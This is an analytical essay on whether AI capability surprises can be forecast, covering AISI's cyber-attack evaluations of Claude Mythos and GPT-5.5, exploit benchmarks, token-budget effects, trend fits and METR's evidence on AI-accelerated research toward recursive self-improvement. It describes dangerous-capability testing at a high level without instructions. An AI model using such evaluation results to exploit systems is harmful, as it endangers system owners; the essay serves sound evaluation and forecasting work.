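A tester who records only finished attempts would see a model that can't do the task, followed by one that sometimes can. Even with 100 attempts, she would have a 92% chance of seeing no success from the model in the top row. If she had counted completed steps instead, she would have seen the average rise from 2 to 8 and expected finished attempts soon.

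Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the sudden gains in language models are of this kind. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes the debate. In the BIG-bench project, 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks for language models. On most tasks, scores rose smoothly with model size, but on some they stayed near zero and then jumped. In August 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent", meaning that small models lack them, large models have them, and nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the small ones.

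In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that emergence was a "mirage" produced by the scoring. The addition tests gave no credit for a nearly correct sum, so a model that answered 376 to 100 + 278 scored no higher than one that answered −9.34. When the researchers scored the answers digit by digit, the models improved gradually as they grew.

GPT-3's climb from under 1% to 8% and then 80% on three-digit addition looks less sudden when measured digit by digit. If a sum has three digits and the model is equally likely to get each of them right, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these scores, or under 22%, about 43% and about 93%. The last step is a tenfold jump in correct sums but only about a doubling in correct digits. (Real digits aren't independent, because of carrying.)

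Both sides accepted that large models can do things that small ones can't. Wei defended the original reports by arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University pointed out that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when. GPT-3 learned to add at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion, which supports her point. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic argued that some jumps remain even in one-step tasks with continuous scoring. His objection is the most serious, because partial credit can't smooth out a jump in a task with only one step.

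Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a forecaster with the right measure would often have had some warning, but not that anyone had chosen that measure beforehand. Even after a surprise, partial scores can show whether earlier models were close to succeeding, and AISI's results for Mythos include such scores.

In the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. They give the example of models that improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. That improvement came from a change in the prompt, so the models had the ability before anyone saw it.

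### Earlier systems that testers held back

Changing the prompts, tools or settings can draw more out of an unchanged model. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two memory settings. The simplest way to do this is to let the model work for longer. An AI agent works by producing tokens, fragments of text a little shorter than a word on average, and testers cap the number of tokens to keep tests affordable.

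AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes what happened when AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reran some of their private cyber tests with unusually high token caps. Models released around November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. Raising the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. An attempt at the higher cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a determined user could easily have afforded longer attempts than the usual tests allowed.

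Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. Someone who had seen only the 5% result would mistake a successor's 30% at the larger budget for a large improvement, even if the two models were equally good.

A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. For 289 tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time a skilled human takes. Token use grew almost in proportion to human time. An hour-long task took millions of tokens, and AISI estimates that a week-long task would take billions.

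This can distort comparisons between models a good deal. AISI estimated 80% time horizons under two caps:

| Model | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

The frontier model's 14 hours is 21 times the older model's 40 minutes, but the two results were obtained with different budgets. With equal budgets, the gap is threefold at the lower cap and 3.5-fold at the higher one. Measured in doublings, more than half of the 21-fold gap comes from the difference in budget.

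Raising both budgets made the gap between the models slightly wider. AISI found more generally that newer models gain more from extra tokens. So if testers held back the earlier models, fairer tests won't necessarily shrink the new model's lead. They will raise the baseline, but they may raise the new model's score even more.

Extra tokens don't help everywhere. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks larger budgets help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. AISI and Irregular couldn't say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the surrounding software, which condensed old material so the agent could keep track of it.

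An older model can't always match a newer one by using more computing power when it runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models trained with more computing power score higher at any given amount of computation per task. Extra computation at the time of use can make up for less training, but a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as many computations per task to compensate. Larger models also gain more per token on long, hard tasks, which are the ones that tend to cause surprises.

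### Abilities that improve while nobody measures them

An ability can grow as a by-product of general training. If it doubles every six months and testers measure it every 18 months, each result will be eight times the previous one, even though the growth was steady. If nobody has measured it before, the first test will show all the progress to date at once.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic did not train Mythos on security tasks, and the model's cyber skills arose from its training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. This is plausible, since repairing a flaw in a program requires some of the knowledge an attacker needs. Outsiders can't check the claim because Anthropic does not publish its training data.

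According to the rough timeline in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Mythos, early signs in training pointed to "very strong general capabilities", and the company held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use the first version widely on 24 February. Its tests then showed what the card calls a "striking leap" in cyber skills. Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company had therefore expected a strong model, but the card does not say whether Anthropic had expected one this strong at hacking.

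GPT-5.5 provides some evidence on Anthropic's explanation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took OpenAI's result as a sign that cyber skills are increasingly a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If the skill had depended on a method only Anthropic had, a rival would probably have taken longer to match it. But the match would be just as likely if both companies had trained their models on security tasks, as developers with the same customers might. So GPT-5.5 is good evidence that the leap didn't depend on such a method, and weaker evidence that it was unintended.

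AISI has also been testing the cyber ability of AI models since 2023, when it began with questions in a chat window. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that models already showed sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. An observer who knew this would have started from a fairly high baseline. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Anthropic released Mythos, no public test of building working exploits (attacks that use a known flaw) was hard enough to measure it. Cheng, Lucas and their colleagues all work at Anthropic or collaborate with it. Two harder tests appeared over the following month, and researchers also ran older models on them, which established a baseline after the fact.

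### AISI's simulated network attack

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 with the same budget of 100 million tokens.

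Mythos was the first to finish, but the step counts suggest a smaller change than the arrival of a new ability. If all steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first mistake, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would mean a reliability of about 95.3% per step, and Mythos's average of 22 would mean about 97.6%. Mythos would then have made mistakes about half as often, which is a large gain in an existing ability. On the same assumptions, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 22% of its attempts and Mythos about 46%. Neither did that well, probably because some late steps are harder than the early ones or because the tokens ran out.

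The number of completed attacks is weak evidence by itself. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had three successes between them, one particular model would have all three about one time in ten. The average number of steps uses more of the data from each attempt, so it is the better guide to Mythos's lead.

AISI later ran GPT-5.5 on the same simulation and first reported that it finished 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10. AISI also has a set of shorter exercises in which a model must get past a system's security to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the expert-level ones, The Decoder reports, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. AISI's April post had put Mythos at 73%, so Mythos's score changed between the two reports by more than the gap between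 the two models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 52.4% and 48.6%, so each company's newest model was about 20 points ahead of its other one.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* compared this result with Anthropic's estimate that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. The rival had matched the early checkpoint of Mythos that AISI tested first, a version saved partway through training, so the result doesn't by itself show that the estimate was badly wrong. When AISI tested a newer checkpoint, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before.

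Six successes against three is still weak evidence that one model is better. If two equally good models had nine successes between them, a given one of the two would have six or more nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result makes a real difference more likely. AISI concluded that its estimate of the best systems' abilities can change noticeably with later versions of the same model.

The simulations are also easier than real networks because they have no active defenders and don't penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI says only that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended systems after someone has given it network access. The easier conditions limit what the test shows about danger, but they were the same for every model, so they don't favour any model in a comparison.

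### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence. It separates finding flaws in software from developing exploits for them, two skills that Anthropic's announcement had mentioned together and both of which an attacker needs.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend line to the scores since early 2025. The version of Mythos that Anthropic's partners received was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 2–3 months ahead. Some people saw no difference between the companies' models because the early Mythos checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, and because they were using older benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum score. On newer benchmarks that left room for higher scores, the later Mythos was clearly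 better.

Older models have also been tested most usefully on the newer benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues describe two of these. One, ExploitBench, contains 41 known, already repaired flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. When all the models ran in the same harness with a limit of 300 turns, Mythos built a complete exploit for 21 of the flaws, and no other model built any. One rival built 2, but only in its developer's own harness, so better tools were enough to raise its score above zero.

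A score of 21 to 0 exaggerates how sudden the change was, because the older models had made some progress towards a complete exploit. The benchmark also records 16 partial results along the way. All the models managed the easiest of them, and those since Opus 4.6 got somewhat further.

The second benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 known flaws and gives each model two hours. Mythos succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Counting successes that used a different flaw from the intended one raises the totals to 226 and 36 and lowers the ratio from about 10 to about 6. Each model ran in the harness its developer recommends, which is a fair way to draw out its best work. Mythos and Opus 4.6 both come from Anthropic, so the harness probably explains little of the gap between them.

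Anthropic tested its own models on both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's makers checked the results and transcripts afterwards. A subtler reason for caution is that both benchmarks came out after people had learned how strong Mythos was. If a test is hard enough to challenge the best model, the others tend to score near zero, and it is hard to tell from their scores how far behind they are. Epoch's index reduces this problem by including easier benchmarks too, and it still puts Mythos well above the trend.

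The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch counted publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity at 21 organisations that had used Mythos or similar models. In April the count was 2.4 times the 2025 average, and in May it was 3.6 times. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. If the number of flaws found grows with the square root of spending, a 13-fold increase in spending would produce the May figure without any improvement in the model. Separating the effect of a better model from that of more spending would require knowing what these organisations spent on searching before April.

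Some evidence suggests that earlier systems were already good at finding security flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. But recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it in a large program, so this sets only a loose lower limit on what those models could do.

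Mythos also searched for flaws in curl, a data transfer program whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. It reported five, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools. Epoch thinks this shows how good those tools were. Curl may also have had few flaws left, in which case even a far better tool would have found almost nothing, and we could learn little from the result about whether Mythos is better.

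Partners reported favourably on Mythos, but they had free access to it and are not neutral. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers but noted that it had found no new types of flaw. Several users praised its low rate of false alarms. Epoch thinks this may be the practical gain, because people have to check every reported flaw and fewer false alarms save them a lot of work.

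### Running old and new systems under the same conditions

Those who regard Mythos as a real advance can point to a wide lead in developing exploits and to the first completed attack on AISI's network. Those who think people overstated it can point to GPT-5.5, to the February jump with Opus 4.6, and to the spending behind the flaw counts. The way to decide between them is to give old and new systems the same tools and budget and then compare how far each of them gets. Much of that evidence now exists:

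| Test | Conditions | Other models | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated network, average steps out of 32 | 100 million tokens each | Opus 4.6: 16 | 22 |
| AISI's expert exercises | AISI's own set-up | GPT-5.4: 52.4%; GPT-5.5: 71.4% | 68.6% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits for 41 flaws | Same harness, 300 turns | 0 for every other model | 21 |
| ExploitGym, exploits for 898 flaws | Two hours, developer's harness | Opus 4.6: 15 | 157 |
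| Anthropic's private test of finding flaws in open-source software | Anthropic's own set-up | Opus 4.8: 61.5% | 76.7% |

The results support a real advance in developing exploits. Mythos kept a large lead over Opus 4.6 when both had the same budget, so an observer who had blamed the baseline for the whole gap should change her mind. The last row is the closest to a fair test of finding flaws. According to Epoch AI, it counts the programs in which a model found a flaw serious enough to cause a crash, though the test also measures some skill at exploiting flaws. Mythos's 15-point lead there is a solid improvement, but much smaller than the tenfold gap on ExploitGym. That lead is over Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.6, so the lead over the model that Mythos succeeded may be larger.

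A tester could settle the question about finding flaws by giving Opus 4.6 and Mythos the same programs and the same budget, then counting the real flaws and false alarms each reported. The programs should be ones that have had little checking, so that there are still plenty of flaws to find.

Comparing models at equal token budgets favours those that cost more per token, because an attacker or defender with a fixed sum of money would buy more tokens from a cheaper model. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released before Mythos on AISI's two simulations, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If Opus 4.6 gained that much, it went from about 10 steps to 16. Another tenfold increase that added as many steps would take it to about 22, the same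 as Mythos.

So Opus 4.6 with a billion tokens might have done about as well on this simulation as Mythos did with 100 million. No one has published such a run, and the trend may not continue that far. If it does, a user with enough money and time could already get close to Mythos's ability in February, and the main change in April was the price. Mythos, too, was still improving when its 100 million tokens ran out.

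## Is the surprise a single jump or a sign of faster progress?

Epoch AI estimates that the version of Mythos given to Anthropic's partners was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits. That estimate covers only one model, in spring 2026. Later models might keep that lead, extend it or lose it, and forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on which happens.

Suppose an ability doubles every four months, and a new system arrives at twice the level that the trend predicted for today. If we call the predicted level 1, the old forecast for a year from now was 8, because a year contains three doublings. The new forecast depends on what caused the surprise:

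| Cause | True level today | Forecast a year from now |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky or faulty reading | 1 | 8 |
| Progress brought forward | 2 | 8 |
| Lasting single jump | 2 | 16 |
| Jump, followed by doubling every three months | 2 | 32 |

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations that would make Mythos a single jump. The result might be a fluke. Anthropic had lagged behind its rivals on Epoch's general index of capability and may have caught up. Or it may have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, producing abilities that would otherwise have come with later models. In that case, the next few models would add less than usual until the trend caught up with Mythos.

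### How long it takes to tell them apart

A single reading can't distinguish a lasting jump from faster growth, because today's level is 2 under both. The two forecasts then move apart by one doubling a year, or a twelfth of a doubling a month. Individual models scatter around any trend, because of measurement error and because some developers do better than others. If the typical scatter is half a doubling (a factor of about 1.4), the forecasts take six months to differ by even that much.

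An observer can estimate the new growth rate by fitting a line through the surprising model and those that follow it. The standard error of the line's slope, in doublings per month, is

s / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

where s is the scatter, t is the date of each model in months and t̄ is the average date. Suppose a new leading model appears every two months. The observer wants an 80% chance of noticing faster growth if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. She then needs:

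| Scatter, in doublings | Change in doubling time | Further models | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 months to 3 | 5 | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months to 3 | 8 | 16 months |
| 1 | 4 months to 3 | 13 | 26 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months to 2 | 4 | 8 months |

More frequent models would not shorten the wait much, because the precision of the slope depends mostly on how much time the data cover. With a scatter of half a doubling, a new model every month would cut the wait only from 16 months to 13. The table also understates the wait, because it assumes that she knows the old growth rate exactly.

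Until then, she should keep both forecasts and attach a probability to each. Suppose she gives faster growth a 30% chance, so her forecast for next year is 16 with probability 70% and 32 with probability 30%. If a model released six months later scores exactly what faster growth predicts, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, because both of the readings she is comparing are noisy, and her 30% rises to 35%. If the next reading instead comes after a full year and also matches the faster-growth forecast, the ratio is 2.7 and her probability rises to 54%.

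The two forecasts differ more in how high the ability will be than in when it will reach a given level. It reaches 16 after twelve months in one forecast and after nine in the other. Somebody who has to be ready for that level can plan for nine months without deciding which forecast is right.

Many trackers add the new model to the old data and refit one line. If ten earlier models, one every two months, sat exactly on the four-month trend, an eleventh at twice the expected level would shorten the estimated doubling time only to 3.7 months. The line would forecast 12 for a year ahead, below both 16 and 32, because the fit treats about two-thirds of the surprise as scatter. Todd is right that a single data point barely moves the best-guess trend, but that would be true even if growth had sped up.

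### AISI's doubling times

AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take an expert, and tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* called an estimated upper bound on the doubling time. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate gives 8-fold growth and the second 34-fold.

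Progress didn't speed up that much between November and February. The report's data start in early 2023, when models managed tasks of less than ten minutes, while the 4.7-month estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length. A good part of the difference comes from leaving out the slower early years. Dropping any one model from the later period moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

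AISI then tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both were well above either trend. It declined to announce a new trend, writing that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

That judgment was right given its data. Strong results from two companies make a fluke less likely. But the models appeared within weeks of each other, so we can learn almost nothing from them about the rate of progress. The suite also had almost no room left to measure further progress. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours, and AISI had timed few people on them. Mythos completed all six every time, even with AISI's low cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and it completed the sixth whenever AISI lifted the cap.

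The ceiling also makes it less useful to wait for more models. If the next three also complete all six tasks, the suite will show no growth, whatever the true rate. AISI says it is building harder tests, and it will need them before results from further models can help show whether progress has sped up.

### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons cover a wider range of software work than AISI's. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first put the doubling time at seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Its original report noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but this was based on only six models. With more models, METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The article acknowledges that some of the change may be an artefact.

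An apparent acceleration may come from the scale itself. Models improving at a steady rate would quickly cross the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, so progress would appear to speed up and then slow down.

AISI fitted a line to METR's 80% time horizons and got a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos and 4.0 months with it. Almost any single outlier would change the fit only slightly, so the small change is weak evidence that Mythos was on trend.

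The doubling time is more robust than the horizons it is calculated from. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change how quickly they double. The reanalysis could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and recent growth look slower than it was.

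The most dramatic early estimate for Mythos came from a forum discussion of its system card on the day Anthropic announced the model. One commenter converted SWE-bench Verified scores into 50% time horizons, getting 6 hours for Opus 4.6 (80.8%) and 34 hours for Mythos (93.9%). Another commenter calculated that this implied a doubling time of about 24 days, compared with the usual four months.

The method's author had never published it because the benchmark seemed to saturate well below 100%. The author warned that without knowing the saturation point, the resulting horizons could be almost anything. If a perfect model would score 100%, the move from 80.8% to 93.9% multiplies the odds of solving a problem by 3.7. If faulty problems limit a perfect model to 95%, the odds on the sound problems rise 15-fold, and the horizon would come out far longer. OpenAI's audit implied that a model with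 no inside knowledge could score only about 84%. In that case, Mythos got about ten points from problems with faulty tests, and the method breaks down. METR's own estimate a month later was at least 16 hours, with a wide interval.

Newsroom America reports that growth on tasks a program can check has continued exponentially on METR's updated plot of November 2026. But Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of their post that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

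### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Steady progress forms a straight line when scores are plotted over time, so a single jump moves the line up and faster progress makes it steeper.

Progress has already sped up once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best score began growing 90% faster. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. To find the shape of the change, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* then fitted several curves to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and the best description was two separate lines, one for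 reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as fast as that of the other models.

When developers introduced reasoning models, capabilities jumped and progress also sped up. That precedent is a reason not to give faster progress a tiny probability after a surprise, although one case can't justify a precise figure. Even with well over a year of later models, Epoch couldn't pin down the growth rate, because several other curves fitted each measure nearly as well.

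The best score on the broad index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, GPT-5's score of 150 would be followed by a best score of about 166 in September 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Astra was therefore almost exactly on the index's trend, even though it had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 against Sol's 7.8%. A large gain on one test tends to disappear in an average over many, partly because developers' gains are uneven. Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167.

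The blogger thezvi reported at the end of November 2026 that Epoch rated GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness. OpenAI's best score had risen by 55 points in about three months and then by less than 8 in the next three. That looks like a single jump, but the score couldn't have risen by another 55 points because only 37 remained after the first rise.

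### Anthropic's search for a bend in its own trend

For Mythos's system card, Anthropic built its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. From its own models, it kept only those that had raised the company's record. It then fitted one line to the models before a breakpoint and another to those after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos.

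The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint. Forecasting AI Futures reports that growth went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. In the second case, the later line rests on only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos.

A single jump could have produced much the same range. Reading from Anthropic's graph, Forecasting AI Futures puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos at about 161. That is 8 points in two months, of which the old rate would account for 2.6, leaving a jump of about 5.4. If we draw a straight line from each breakpoint to Mythos, assuming the old rate plus this one jump, the result is:

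| Breakpoint | Points gained | Growth per year | Ratio to the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before Mythos (Opus 4.6) | 8 | 48 | 3.1 |
| Four and a half months before (Opus 4.5) | 11.2 | 30 | 1.9 |
| A year before | 21 | 21 | 1.35 |

The ratio is large when the breakpoint is close to the jump and shrinks as the same 5.4 points are spread over more time. If growth had sped up, the ratio would stay high as more models were released.

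Anthropic acknowledged that few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos precisely, so its score had wide error bars and could have been higher or lower with a different reasonable selection of benchmarks. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend when it first appeared. It concluded that its trend had bent upwards, but it didn't know whether the bend would continue.

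The cause of a bend in the trend is also evidence about whether faster progress will continue. A discovery by human researchers may produce only one jump, while AI systems that speed up research could keep raising the growth rate. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, done without much help from the AI models of the time. This is its most direct evidence, but it could give few details because the research was confidential. It also noted that the slope leading up to Mythos reflects help from earlier models, and that Mythos's own effect on research would appear only in its successors.

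Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive (the geometric mean of widely varying answers). Anthropic calculated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40-fold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain speeds it up by a factor of only about 1.3. Several major research contributions that early claims credited to Mythos alone also turned out to be smaller than they first looked.

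### Anthropic's unreleased models

METR returned to the question in autumn 2026 with access to Anthropic's internal data. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Since October 2025, AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

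If the only change had been a single 5.4-point jump, the ratio a year after the breakpoint should have been roughly 1.35 to 1.5, depending on how one fits the line. METR's estimate is higher, and the bottom of its interval is about 1.5, so the data favour faster growth over a single jump at Mythos, though not overwhelmingly. According to thezvi, one can still argue from the public models alone that there was a step at Mythos and the rate was otherwise unchanged, but not after adding the internal models. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says the data included three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen.

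An unreleased model will look ahead of schedule if it is dated by the end of its training while older models are dated by their release. If scores rise 15 points a year, a two-month difference would make the new model appear 2.5 points further ahead. This would look like a single jump, and it would look like faster growth only if the delay between training and release kept getting longer.

METR judged that most of the current acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos, since human discoveries could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have sustained it. But outsiders can't check the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration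 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report also states that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Epoch's index had stayed on its old trend line up to September, but that doesn't necessarily contradict METR. The index tracks the best public score from any company. A developer that starts 8 points behind the leaders and gains 30 points a year to their 15 catches up in about six months without raising the record. After that, its faster growth has to show in the index unless it keeps its best models private. Anthropic was doing this to some extent. As thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 comes from an older model than the newest one in METR's data. If the faster trend is real, later releases should lift the index above its line of 15 points a year.

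There is also evidence that benchmark progress overstates progress in practical use. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Both findings could be correct, because METR studied a different company and OpenAI's requests were less tidy than benchmark tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. The test measured the models at one date, so Epoch would have to repeat it on later models to measure how fast they are improving.

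## How often are forecasters surprised, and do they revise enough?

Forecasters have been putting probabilities on AI results since before ChatGPT came out, and enough of their questions have now resolved to check how accurate they were. In a few cases, researchers also went back to the same people after a surprise, so we can see how much they revised their forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, rewarding accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a proven record in scored tournaments, and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear war. The institute's analysis, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

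The largest misses were on AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for secondary-school students. Models also did much better than expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

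| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, since faster progress in language models would make all of them more likely. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' forecasts a 1-in-500 chance. If the four always occurred together, the superforecasters would have had only one surprise, with a 1-in-43 chance. The right figure for the superforecasters is somewhere between 1 in 43 and 1 in 32,000, and the data can't narrow it further.

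The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So a general habit of underestimating new technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

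Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend algorithm.

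### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, invited its readers to make forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 entries. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. This group was therefore much more bullish than the 2022 one.

| Quantity | Level at the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
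|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
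| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from Cybench and to a lesser extent OSWorld. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons for their Cybench forecasts and found two likely mistakes. Some respondents judged by how hard the test seemed and didn't extrapolate from past scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing a high score because it would suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks.

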